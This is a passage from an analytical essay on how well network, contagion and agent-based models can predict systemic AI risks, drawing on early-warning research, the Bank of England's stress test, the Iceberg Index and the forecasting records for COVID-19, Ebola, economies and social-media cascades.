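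Their remedy comes from evolutionary biology, where a "neutral model" includes every known process except the one under test. If real data look no different from the neutral model's output, the data do not support the proposed mechanism. This standard is demanding because the result depends heavily on what the baseline includes, as the dispute over whether AI systems share the same errors also shows. The best defence of mechanistic models is that they usually make several predictions. Two models may predict the same final distribution but differ on how it grows over time or what happens when a hub is removed, and researchers can test those predictions.

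### Warning signals and the systems that never tipped

A system close to a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. If it retains a fraction *a* of each disturbance from one day to the next, and the daily shocks have variance s², the system's own variance is s²/(1 − a²). This is 1.3 times s² when *a* is 0.5 and 5.3 times s² when *a* is 0.9. As *a* rises, each day's value also resembles the previous day's more closely. Researchers therefore look for rising variance and rising correlation over time as early warnings. Kasirzadeh recommends this kind of monitoring for accumulating AI harms.

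Most tests of these signals started from systems already known to have collapsed, such as lakes that turned murky or past climates that changed abruptly. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed that selecting systems this way is misleading. They simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point but sometimes switched state by chance. When they selected only the runs that had switched, the usual indicators gave false alarms more often than they should. A chance collapse tends to need several shocks in the same direction, and such a series looks like slow recovery.

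The fallacy in the title is confusing the chance of a signal given a collapse with the chance of a collapse given a signal. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 systems, 10 will collapse. If the signal appears in 80% of those 10 and in 10% of the other 990, there will be 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Only about 7% of the alarms will be correct, but a study limited to the 10 collapses would report a success rate of 80%.

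Later work has not resolved the question. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 years of case studies and found that most early warnings had performed well in the majority of them. This is encouraging, but any bias in how the published cases were selected also affects the review. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) tested the indicators on plankton records from several lakes. Few of the abrupt changes in the records were tipping points in the strict sense, and most of the indicators did no better than chance.

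Experiments with a comparison group avoid the selection problem. In *Early warnings of regime shifts*, Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory fish to one lake and left a similar lake alone. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. So early warnings can work when a known pressure pushes a system slowly towards a threshold and people measure the system often. Kertész and colleagues report that researchers have seen similar signals in social media activity, opinion polarisation and information cascades. To use these signals as alarms, one would also need to know how often they appear in societies where no abrupt shift follows.

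### Opinion models with more settings than data

Models of opinion usually represent each person's view as a number and give a rule for how it changes when people meet. *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (Deffuant and colleagues, 2000) uses a scale from 0 to 1. When two people meet, their views move closer together, but only if they differ by less than a set limit. With a limit of 0.5, everyone ends up with nearly the same opinion. At 0.2, the population splits into two large camps, and smaller limits produce more camps.

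A modeller who sees a country divided into two camps can therefore choose a limit of 0.2 and reproduce the division. The match is poor evidence for the model, because nobody measured the limit in real people. A model in which people move away from views they dislike can also end with two camps, but it can lead to different policy advice. Suppose a recommendation algorithm started showing users more distant opinions. In Deffuant's model, users would ignore opinions beyond their limit, so the change would do no harm. In the other model, it would drive the camps further apart. Adding more settings, such as stubborn individuals or a changing network, makes a good fit easier to get and less informative.

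Flache and colleagues (2017), in *Models of Social Influence*, reviewed both kinds of model, along with simpler ones in which people's opinions always move closer together. They concluded that theoretical studies had multiplied while empirical work remained scarce, both on the rules individuals follow and on the collective outcomes. In *A Survey of Agent-Based Modeling Practices*, Heath, Hill and Ciarallo (2009) examined 279 articles from many fields and judged about two-thirds of the models to be incompletely validated. Their survey covered articles only up to 2008 and was not limited to opinion models, so it's only a rough guide to current practice.

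Kertész and colleagues, who defend this style of research, concede that opinions are very hard to measure and may be uncertain, tied to identity or expressed for strategic reasons. They treat elections and pre-election polls as a partial exception, where surprisingly simple models sometimes explain a good deal. They also argue that opinion models are mainly useful for isolating mechanisms. That argument justifies using a model as Schelling used his, but it doesn't justify claiming that AI will polarise a particular country by a particular amount. Replacing simple rules with language models makes the simulated people more lifelike, but researchers still need to check their behaviour against that of real people.

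### Questions to ask of a model

When a model predicts that the failure of one AI provider would spread through a country's hospitals, readers should first ask what its builders measured. They may have surveyed which hospitals use the provider and which ones share patient records, or they may have generated a random network with a plausible average number of connections per hospital. Readers should then ask what the builders assumed, for example that a hospital stops admitting patients when its AI service fails, and whether the result holds if half the hospitals can switch to paper.

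Finally, some possible result should count against the model. If failures spread between hospitals, then among hospitals that never used the provider, those that share records with a failed hospital should fail more often than those that do not. If they fail equally often, a common cause is the better explanation. A model that could fit either result makes no prediction about contagion, even if it closely reproduces the total number of failures.

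## The case for simulations as stress tests rather than forecasts

On the third view, a simulation of society is like a load test on a bridge. Engineers can find out how much weight a bridge will bear without predicting which lorry will cross it or when. A model of connected organisations might likewise show where they would fail and which remedy would help most, even if nobody can forecast the trigger.

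### Reasons to model other than prediction

The best-known defence of this view is *Why Model?* (2008) by Joshua Epstein, who helped to develop agent-based modelling. *Why Model?* lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model. They include explaining how something happens, working out which data to collect, putting bounds on plausible outcomes and exposing trade-offs between policies. Epstein points out that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already using a model, but one with hidden assumptions. An official who assumes that hospitals could cope without their AI services is doing the same. Writing the assumptions down lets other people see what follows from them and change them one at a time.

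Epstein also argues that a theory can explain events without predicting them. Plate tectonics, for example, explains earthquakes, but it cannot predict when and where the next one will strike. Thompson and Derr (2009), in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*, reply that this example supports the opposite conclusion. They argue that plate tectonics does predict roughly where earthquakes happen, and that it is a good explanation only to that extent. It can neither predict nor explain an earthquake of a certain size hitting a certain town on a certain day.

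The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Epstein accepts that models may predict statistical regularities such as the distribution of epidemic sizes. But Thompson and Derr's point limits what people can claim from a stress test. Even if a model cannot predict when a crisis will happen, it should imply something people can check, such as which organisations would fail first.

### A simulator of world society

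In *FuturICT*, the physicist Dirk Helbing (2011) proposed a "Living Earth Simulator" that would join many models of economies, conflicts, diseases and infrastructure and feed them live data from phones and other sensors. Politicians and citizens would use it as a "Policy Wind Tunnel" to try out decisions before making them. Helbing expected the knowledge gained, if properly applied, to reduce problems such as financial crises, crime and pandemics by 10% to 30%.

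That estimate rested on earlier successes in managing complex systems, because the simulator did not yet exist. One of Helbing's examples is traffic lights that respond to approaching groups of vehicles and coordinate with neighbouring junctions, which can shorten delays for everyone. But a city can compare two ways of running its traffic lights within weeks, and nobody can run such a comparison on financial crises.

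Helbing did not aim for long-term forecasts, and he accepted that the exact timing of social events is generally hard to forecast. He distinguished forecasting *when* something will happen from modelling *under what conditions* it is likely to happen, and argued that only the second is necessary to judge how robust a system is. Modelling those conditions is still demanding, because they depend on who is linked to whom and how each reacts. He also hoped for short-term probabilistic forecasts, like those for the weather.

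FuturICT was one of six finalists, out of 21 candidates, in a European Commission competition that offered each winner up to €1 billion over ten years. On 28 January 2013 the Commission chose two other projects, on graphene and the human brain, according to *Flagships of Science* from CORDIS, the EU's research news service. Nobody built the simulator, so the claims made for it remain untested.

### How the Bank of England ran a stress test

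The Bank of England has run a much narrower exercise, limited to one country's core financial markets and a shock lasting ten working days. Regulators' stress tests usually check whether individual firms in one sector could withstand a shock, and leave out how those firms would affect everyone else. The Bank of England (2024) gave the same scenario to around 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, and consulted about 20 other firms. In the scenario, a geopolitical crisis drives down bond prices and a medium-sized hedge fund defaults.

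In the first round, each investment firm modelled its losses day by day and reported what it would sell, buy or borrow. The banks reported whom they would lend to and what they would buy. The Bank of England added up the answers, scaled them to the whole market and looked for mismatches in what firms expected of each other. The combined reactions pointed to trouble in corporate bonds and in lending, so in the second round the Bank made the firms' reactions part of the shock by worsening conditions in both, and asked the firms how they would respond.

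Using real firms, with their own risk models and staff, instead of simulated agents removes some guesswork, but a firm may act differently in a crisis than it says it would.

The clearest finding concerned repo, a form of short-term borrowing against bonds. More than half of the participating fund managers saw extra repo as a way to meet at least some urgent cash needs. The banks' answers implied that over a third of these managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. Testing the funds or the banks alone would not have revealed that the funds' plans for raising cash conflicted with the banks' prudent limits on risk.

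The exercise also traced how pressure would move between sectors. Many pension schemes use funds that borrow to protect them against changes in interest rates. After a crisis in 2022, regulators had these funds hold larger safety buffers, which helped keep the government bond market stable in the scenario. But the funds then rushed to refill their buffers and asked pension schemes for an estimated £16.5 billion. To raise it, the schemes sold assets and withdrew cash from other funds, including corporate bond funds, which had to sell about £7 billion of assets. Insurers and banks were selling corporate bonds too. Sell orders for about £3 billion of sterling corporate bonds found no buyer, so prices would have had to fall further. The Bank found no evidence that those price falls would trigger significant further sales.

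The government bond market narrowly passed the test. Sales used up 70% of the amount that banks were willing to hold without charging more, and would have reached 130% if hedging against interest rate changes had become much harder. The positions used in the test also went out of date quickly. Hedge funds were net lenders in the repo market in October 2023, but a year later they were net borrowers of about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that a similar shock then, with a 10% cut in repo lending to hedge funds, could more than double the sales of government bonds. It calls the exercise hypothetical and "not a forecast", and considers it most useful for understanding how firms behave and interact.

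In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank, Breeden (2026) argues that AI makes such exercises more important because AI agents that react alike to the same trigger could worsen market swings. The Bank is experimenting with simulated AI traders in Project Logos, and Breeden suggests that such simulations could also test safeguards such as market-wide trading halts. The 2024 scenario was a geopolitical shock, so it offers a method for studying AI risk but no evidence of its size.

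### How an exposure estimate became a forecast

People can mistake a scenario for a forecast even when its makers warn them not to. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) represents 151 million American workers as agents, each with an occupation, a location and a set of skills. It also lists over 13,000 AI tools by the skills they can perform. The index adds up the wage value of the skills that workers and AI tools share. This overlap is worth 2.2% of all US wages (about $211 billion) in computing and technology jobs, and 11.7% (about $1.2 trillion) in the wider range of administrative, financial and professional work.

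Chopra and colleagues state that the index does not predict job losses or how fast firms will adopt AI. They compare it to a map of earthquake zones, which shows which areas are exposed but not when an earthquake will come. They acknowledge that the index is an upper bound, because it assumes that if AI can perform a skill in one job, it can perform that skill in others.

The 11.7% is a weighted sum, not the result of simulated workers interacting. Chopra and colleagues leave it to future work to simulate how adoption might spread. They open their paper by claiming that AI's effects cascade through supply chains and local economies, but the index does not test this.

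The press reported the share of wages as a share of workers. The headline of Smith's *MIT report* (2025) in *Fortune* was that AI "can already replace nearly 12% of the U.S. workforce". Quartz also reported that AI could replace nearly 12% of workers, and CBS News titled its article *AI can already do the work of 12% of America's workforce*. But if AI could do one hour of everyone's eight-hour day, the score would be about 12% even though AI might not be able to replace a single worker. Project Iceberg makes the same distinction in its question-and-answer sheet, *The Iceberg Index*, which defines the score as a share of wage value, "not 12% of jobs".

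Smith also wrote that the study focuses on work that AI can do at a competitive or lower cost, but Project Iceberg lists economic incentives among the factors the index leaves out. Both Smith and CBS News do explain later in their articles that the study does not forecast job losses.

Chopra and colleagues contributed to this confusion by describing the 2.2% as "visible AI adoption", although it too measures what AI could do, not what firms have adopted. According to the MIT Media Lab, Tennessee has made the index its framework for monitoring AI's impact on its workforce. The index alone is poorly suited to that job, because Tennessee's score would be the same if no employer in the state used the tools.

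### Can a scenario be wrong?

The main objection to stress tests is that no outcome can contradict them, so no outcome can support them either. A forecast that 12% of jobs will disappear by 2030 can turn out to be wrong. But if a modeller says only that a market *could* stop functioning, and the market then withstands a real shock, the modeller can reply that the shock was different or the firms were better prepared.

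The Iceberg Index comes close to this problem. To check the 2.2% version, Chopra and colleagues sorted US states into three groups by their score, and again by how much people there used Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The two groupings matched for 69% of states, compared with about a third expected by chance. For another 18%, including Texas, the score was high compared with actual use, and the researchers interpreted this as a sign of adoption still to come. On that reading, both a match and a mismatch of this kind count in the index's favor. Later data could show that the interpretation is wrong, if use in Texas grows no faster than in states that started with similar use but lower scores. Neither the original comparison nor this later data would test the 11.7% figure.

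The objection does little to weaken the Bank of England's finding on repo. Fund managers and banks gave incompatible answers about plans they already had, and those answers conflict whether or not a crisis comes. The objection weakens the estimate of £3 billion in unsold bonds more, since that figure depends on the scenario and on firms acting as they said they would.

Defenders also reply that choosing between remedies doesn't require a forecast. Epstein recommends running a model across a huge range of settings to see where its conclusions hold. In the earlier example, a fault in a shared AI model disables ten companies and leads to an expected total of 10/(1 − R) failures, where R is the reproduction number. One remedy is to move half the companies to a second provider, so that the fault disables only five. Another is to have companies check the data they receive from each other, which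 we assume cuts R by a fifth.

| R | Failures with no remedy | With a second provider | With checks on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 33 | 17 | 23 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 50 | 36 |

The second provider is the better choice as long as R is below about 0.83. A regulator who is confident that R lies between 0.3 and 0.7 can choose without knowing its exact value or when the fault will occur. If R might be 0.9, the regulator would need to measure it more precisely before choosing.

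This reply works only if the model has the right structure. Every figure in the third column assumes that the second provider's model does not have the same fault. If it does, the remedy achieves nothing, and trying more values of R would never reveal this. Similarly, someone who tested only the simple contagion model in the study of the Polish power grid could have reached a robust but wrong conclusion about coupling.

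A model is more credible if it reproduces several independent patterns at once. If a wrong model has a one in five chance of matching any one pattern by luck, its chance of matching three is one in 125. This calculation no longer applies if the modeller adjusted the settings until all three patterns fitted. Thompson and Derr argue that Schelling's model of segregation implies another pattern besides separated neighbourhoods: mixed neighbourhoods should contain many intolerant people who are trying to leave, and separated ones many tolerant people who would accept a mix. Thompson and Derr did not test this, but a survey of residents could. Organised discrimination could also separate neighbourhoods, but it would not obviously produce the same pattern of attitudes.

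## Where such models have predicted well and where they have failed

The forecasting record of models of contagion and collective behaviour mostly concerns diseases, economies and online attention, not AI. A forecast counts only if the modeller made it before the outcome or tested it on data not used to build the model. It should also beat a simple baseline, because a forecast that next week will be like this week is often nearly right.

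The record of how well these models predict is incomplete and probably makes them look better than they are. In *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019) point out that researchers rarely evaluate epidemic forecasts, either during an outbreak or afterwards. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) cite a review in which about a quarter of published COVID-19 models came with no evaluation of their performance.

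### The order in which an epidemic reaches countries

The Black Death crossed Europe roughly as a wave, but air travel has broken that pattern. In the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, a country's geographic distance from Mexico explained only 4% of the variation in when it recorded its first case.

*The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena* (Brockmann and Helbing, 2013) replaces kilometres with an "effective distance" computed from passenger numbers. If a share P of the travellers leaving one place go to another, the effective distance from the first to the second is 1 − ln P, so a larger share means a shorter distance. Suppose one in 1,000 travellers leaving city A flies straight to C, which makes the direct distance 7.9. If half of A's travellers go to a hub, B, and a tenth of B's travellers go on to C, the two legs add up to 1.7 + 3.3 = 5.0. The route through B is shorter,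 so it sets the effective distance, and an epidemic that starts in A will most probably reach C through B.

The arrival time is the effective distance divided by a speed. The speed depends on the disease but is the same for every destination, so it cancels out in the ratio of two arrival times. Health officials could therefore estimate relative arrival times early in an outbreak, when they know little about the disease. *Epidemic Arrival Times; Theory, Discussion, and Limitations* (2020) gives the example of predicting that a disease that breaks out in Vancouver will take twice as long to reach Istanbul as to reach Rio de Janeiro.

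In a simulated epidemic that started in Hong Kong, effective distance explained 97% of the variation in arrival times across 4,069 airports, while ordinary distance explained 34%. This is weak evidence about real epidemics, because the simulated disease spread on the same network that Brockmann and Helbing used to compute the distances. H1N1 and the 2003 SARS epidemic provide better evidence. In both, arrival times rose roughly in a straight line with effective distance, though with more scatter than in the simulation. These were not forecasts, since both epidemics were long over when Brockmann and Helbing published their results in 2013, but they calculated the distances from air traffic data without using the arrival dates.

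Brockmann and Helbing also ran the method backwards to find where an outbreak had begun. Given H1N1 case counts from one week at a time, it identified Mexico in three of the four weeks they show and, wrongly, the United States in the last. They then tried it on a 2011 foodborne outbreak of *E. coli* in Germany, using a formula to estimate the flow of food between 412 districts instead of measuring it. The method still identified the right district in three weeks out of four, but several other districts scored almost as well.

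### COVID-19 deaths and cases

COVID-19 brought a much stricter test. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from dozens of teams every week and archived them so that nobody could adjust a forecast after seeing the outcome.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. Teams gave ranges as well as single numbers, and the score penalised ranges that were too wide or that missed the actual number. A naive baseline predicted as many deaths as in the latest week. An ensemble that combined the eligible forecasts had 39% less error than the baseline when forecasting one to four weeks ahead. The ensemble made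 the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to beat the baseline in every location.

Simulating how a disease spreads in detail did not guarantee accuracy. GLEAM, which simulates spread along air routes and commuter flows, had 23% less error than the baseline, while a Carnegie Mellon University time-series model that extrapolates from recent figures had 22% less. The best single model, however, did represent transmission between people, and it had 37% less error. Extra data, such as records of people's movements, did not guarantee accuracy either.

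Forecasts became less accurate as teams looked further ahead. Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts, and for the two teams that forecast all 50 states 20 weeks ahead, the error was 2.9 to 4 times the one-week figure. The baseline's error grew even faster, nearly doubling between one week and four. Eleven models beat the baseline at one week, and 19 beat it at four. A model can therefore be most useful relative to the baseline at a horizon where its own forecasts are less accurate.

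The forecasts were weakest when the trend changed. Models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time.

Case forecasts did worse than death forecasts. Of the 22 teams that Lopez and colleagues compared, only seven beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 beat it for the nation. During the surges in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the forecasts' 95% ranges. In September 2021, the Hub's main ensemble stopped forecasting cases more than one week ahead, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts altogether that December.

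Cramer and colleagues suggest why COVID-19 deaths were easier to forecast than cases. People who die of the disease usually test positive some time before, so forecasters can use recent case counts to predict deaths. They have no comparable advance notice of cases, although officials need case forecasts more because those would give them longer to act.

### The Ebola scenario of 2014

The CDC's projection for Ebola in West Africa has become a standard example of a failed forecast. In September 2014, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* modelled what would happen in Liberia and Sierra Leone without further intervention or changes in behaviour. The model projected about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correction for unreported cases, according to the CDC's *Questions and Answers* on it. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic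 in West Africa* puts the total for the whole epidemic at 28,610 reported infections.

Comparing 1.4 million with 28,610 exaggerates the error, because only the larger number includes unreported cases. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) allows a fairer comparison for 27 December 2014. Assuming no further response, the model had projected 226,000 reported cases in Liberia, about 28 times the actual 8,012. The same method and assumption gave a projection of 7,600 for neighbouring Sierra Leone, which was too low, as the country had 9,409.

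Liberia's figure was highly sensitive to the growth rate. The CDC estimated that cases there were doubling every 15 to 20 days. Between 28 August, when the model's data ended, and 20 January, cases would multiply by about 150 if they doubled every 20 days and by about 800 if they doubled every 15.

The model had projected about 23,000 cases in Liberia by 31 October, but the country had reported 6,525 by then. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, estimated that isolating patients and burying the dead safely had prevented 9,097 cases since 23 September, which is 55% of the difference. When they refitted the model to later data and removed these measures, it gave about 15,300 cases, still a third below the original projection. Either people had begun to change their behaviour before 23 September or the original growth rate was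 too high. The estimate of 9,097 comes from the same model as the projection, so it is not independent evidence that the model was right.

CDC had also modelled a stronger response. Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*, report that this scenario projected 10,000 to 27,000 cases in Liberia by 21 January 2015, and that 8,500 to 24,000 occurred. The upper figures allow for unreported cases. The projection was made four months ahead and matched well, and it deserves as much weight as the failure of the other scenario. But an agency that publishes several scenarios has several chances to be right, and Frieden, then the CDC's director, was assessing the agency's own work. In the model, the epidemic would decline once about 70% of patients were isolated. Washington and Meltzer put the actual share at 55% in a period when cases were already falling.

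A much simpler method did better on the main question. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, published in late 2014, fitted an S-shaped curve to Liberia's case counts without modeling how the virus spreads. The paper correctly concluded from data up to October that exponential growth there had ended. It also projected that the epidemic would infect 0.1% to 0.12% of the population, or roughly 4,400 to 5,300 people, but Liberia passed that total by the end of October.

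### Forecasts that people act on

Frieden and Damon credit the worst-case scenario with helping to set off a massive international response. If they are right, the projection helped prevent the outcome it described, and an official who judged it only by whether 1.4 million people caught Ebola would wrongly count it as a failure. A prediction can also help make itself true, as when a forecast that a bank will fail leads its depositors to withdraw their money.

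A public forecast can still be accurate if the forecaster allows for people's reactions to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that this is possible when the reactions are known and change smoothly with the forecast. Suppose 100,000 people would catch a disease without a warning, and each case in a published forecast leads people to take enough care to prevent one. A forecast of 100,000 would then lead to no cases, but a forecast of 50,000 would lead to 50,000 and be exactly right. Forecasters could not make this adjustment in September 2014 because nobody knew how strongly governments would react to a forecast.

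The COVID-19 forecasters faced a milder form of the problem. The Hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but only seven of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues scored included an explicit assumption that behaviour would change. Kertész and colleagues describe pandemic forecasts as conditional on future interventions and people's compliance with them. They also note that models used in lending, hiring or policing become part of the system they describe.

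A conditional forecast can be tested wherever its condition holds. Researchers can compare the scenario closest to what governments actually did with the outcome, or compare regions that responded differently. Without such a comparison, modelers can defend a bad model as easily as a good one by saying that the predicted outcome would have happened if governments had not acted.

### Economies

In May 2020, Pichler and colleagues published a forecast of the UK's lockdown recession in *Production networks and epidemic spreading*. They expected second-quarter output to be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. The later official estimate was a fall of 22.1%. The median forecast from other institutions and financial firms was 16.6%, and the Bank of England forecast about 30%.

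Pichler and colleagues modeled a network of industries that buy from one another. They asked industry analysts which supplies each industry needs to keep running, whereas a traditional version of the model assumes that an industry must cut its output in proportion to a shortfall in any of its supplies. A steelworks, for example, stops without iron but can run for months without restaurants or management consultants. The traditional assumption would have greatly overstated how far the shutdown spread. The result for the coupled power and communication networks likewise depended on whether a node could work without its partner.

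The forecast was a real but narrow success. It appeared when the quarter was already half over, and the model took the industry closures as given, so it predicted only how a known shock would spread. It was also a single forecast of one recession, and with many forecasters, someone was likely to come close to the right total.

Poledna and colleagues (2023) ran a longer test in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*. They built a model of Austria with millions of agents representing its households and firms, and tested its forecasts of growth, inflation and other aggregates up to three years ahead against data they had held out. They compared it with a statistical model that extrapolates from past relationships between such aggregates, and with a standard economic model in which households and firms plan ahead. The agent-based model was competitive with both. This was an advance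 for a method that critics had long considered too loose to forecast anything, but the enormous extra detail did not greatly improve accuracy. The model's advantage is that it breaks the forecast down by industry, which the simpler models do not do.

### Hits and cascades online

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) directly tested how predictable success is in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

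Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned visitors to eight worlds, which all started with the same songs and no downloads. Different songs became hits in different worlds. One song that ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, as the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. But because every world started with the same songs, a forecaster could not have predicted which of the charts would result by studying the songs beforehand.

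Spread is easier to predict once it has started. Cheng and colleagues (2014), in *Can cascades be predicted?*, predicted whether the number of shares would double for Facebook photos that users had already shared a few times. After five shares, their method was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The speed of the early shares was especially informative. Colbaugh and Glass (2009), in *Predictive Analysis for Social Processes I*, had argued for this kind of approach, arguing that the qualities of a film or a political movement predict little unless the forecaster also accounts for the social process that spreads it.

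Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, call this approach "peeking". It amounts to predicting that something will be popular tomorrow because it is popular today. This can help a marketer adjust a campaign, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to make or which rumour to prepare for. Predicting that something will go from five shares to ten is also very different from predicting that it will reach a million.

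Martin and colleagues therefore tried to predict the size of a cascade before it began. They collected 852 million tweets containing web links from February 2015, trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. The content of a tweet, even combined with the past success of its link, explained less than 5% of the variance in the number of retweets. The average number of retweets the user had received in the past explained far more. The best model, tested on tweets for which every kind of information was available, explained 48% of the variance, only slightly more than the user's past success explained alone. The best earlier study had reached 34%.

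To find out whether better data could close the gap, the researchers simulated cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users. They knew exactly who started each cascade and how infectious it was. They ran each combination of user and infectiousness 1,000 times, and any differences between those runs were due to chance. When all posts were equally infectious, perfect knowledge explained 93% of the variance. When the average R was 0.2 and varied by just 15% between posts, perfect knowledge explained only 60%. Errors in estimating R reduced the figure further.

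The reason is that the size of a simple cascade becomes harder to predict as R rises. If people pass a post on independently of one another, the average size is 1/(1 − R) and the variance is R/(1 − R)³. At an R of 0.2, the average cascade reaches 1.25 people, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. At an R of 0.9, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so even a prediction based on the exact R would usually be far from the actual size. When posts differ in R, the most infectious ones produce most of the variance, and chance also affects them most.

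The existence of a ceiling on predictive accuracy is better established than its exact level. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out communities, complex contagion and people's limited attention, and that their measure gives great weight to the few largest cascades. Although extra features failed on Twitter, other information might help, such as a record of how the platform was ranking posts at that moment. But in the eight music worlds, real people produced different results from identical starting conditions, and better data about those conditions cannot remove that part of the error.

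Averages are much easier to predict than single cases. In the earlier Twitter study, by Bakshy and colleagues, the model explained only about a third of the variance in the size of individual cascades, but when the researchers grouped cascades by predicted size, the average actual sizes matched the predictions almost perfectly. A platform may therefore be able to forecast how much material of a certain kind will spread next week without knowing which posts will spread.

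### Conditions for a good forecast

| What the model predicted | How far ahead | Result, compared with a rival | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a disease reaches each country (Brockmann and Helbing) | Weeks to months | Roughly a straight line with effective distance; kilometres explained 4% for H1N1 | Past epidemics |
| US COVID-19 deaths (Cramer and colleagues) | 1–4 weeks | Ensemble had 39% less error than "no change" | In advance |
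| US COVID-19 cases (Lopez and colleagues) | 1–4 weeks | 7 of 22 teams beat "no change" in states and territories | In advance |
| Ebola in Liberia with no further response (CDC) | 4 months | 226,000 projected, 8,012 reported; a simple curve was closer but too low | In advance, but the condition did not hold |
| UK output in 2020 (Pichler and colleagues) | Weeks | 21.5% fall forecast, 22.1% recorded; median of other forecasts 16.6% | In advance |
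| Austrian economy (Poledna and colleagues) | Up to 3 years | Competitive with standard models | Held-out data |
| Whether a Facebook cascade doubles (Cheng and colleagues) | After 5 shares | Right about 80% of the time; guessing gives 50% | Held-out data |
| Size of a Twitter cascade (Martin and colleagues) | Before it starts | 48% of variance explained; earlier best 34% | Held-out data |

The better results came where modellers had measured the network. Airlines count passengers, statistical offices record what industries buy from one another, and bank regulators hold similar records of loans. The mechanism also has to stay the same throughout the forecast period, but Ebola's growth rate in Liberia changed. Fast feedback helps by exposing failure, as when the Hub's weekly scores gave the CDC grounds to withdraw its case forecasts. The people involved should also react little to the forecast,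 or in a way the forecaster can predict. These conditions are harder to meet over long horizons because behaviour has more time to change.

Of the questions about AI, how a malicious instruction spreads through one company's software agents comes closest to meeting these conditions. The company can log which agents exchange messages, repeat the experiment many times and see each result within minutes. Stability is the weak point, because an update to the underlying model could change how readily agents pass an instruction on, and attackers adapt to defences. An estimate of R may therefore be out of date within weeks.

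Predicting which services will stop when an AI provider has an outage should also be feasible. The mechanism is simple, the outcome is known within hours, and a forecast does not cause the outage. But forecasters would need to know who depends on which provider and, as in the British study, which of those dependencies a customer can do without for a day or a month, and most of that information is private.

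Forecasting which AI-written falsehoods will become popular has the same limit as forecasting retweets, whatever shape the cascades take. The total volume of such falsehoods may be easier to forecast, provided platforms share their data and don't change how they rank posts. Forecasts of how AI traders will behave also have the problem that traders can buy and sell based on the forecast.

Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harms meets none of the conditions under which such models have predicted well. Nobody has measured the links between the harms, AI systems change within months while the scenario unfolds over decades, and the warning is meant to change the outcome. A model of the scenario could still show which assumptions lead to collapse, but no forecasting record yet supports using one to estimate when collapse would happen or how likely it is.

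## Do different AI systems make the same mistakes?

When one provider's model goes offline, all its customers notice at once. A model that stays online but gives wrong answers can also cause many customers to fail at the same time, but this is harder to notice. These failures may also extend beyond one provider's customers, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. The more often they do, the more often users of different models fail together, even if no single model becomes less accurate.

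Suppose ten firms each use an AI system that gets 5% of cases wrong. On average, 0.5 firms err on each case, however the systems are related. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten get the same case wrong is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If all ten use the same model, that chance is 5%.

Most real situations lie between these extremes. The correlation ρ between two systems' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the systems always err on the same cases. When n systems each err with probability p and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the number of errors is

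np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For the ten firms, this is about 0.5 when ρ is 0, 1.8 when ρ is 0.3, and 4.8 when ρ is 1. Even a moderate correlation makes bad days much worse, and the effect grows with the number of systems.

However, the variance does not determine how often *all* the systems fail. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that the correlations between pairs don't determine it either when there are three or more systems. Suppose all ten systems fail on 1.6% of cases, and each errs independently on 3.5% of the rest. Each system's error rate is then 5%, and the correlation is 0.3. But if cases vary smoothly from easy to hard, the same error rate and correlation can produce a joint failure rate of only 0.08%, one-twentieth as high. Most studies of AI errors report figures for pairs of models, so they are an imperfect guide to the risk of all systems failing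 at once.

### How a more accurate algorithm can make decisions worse

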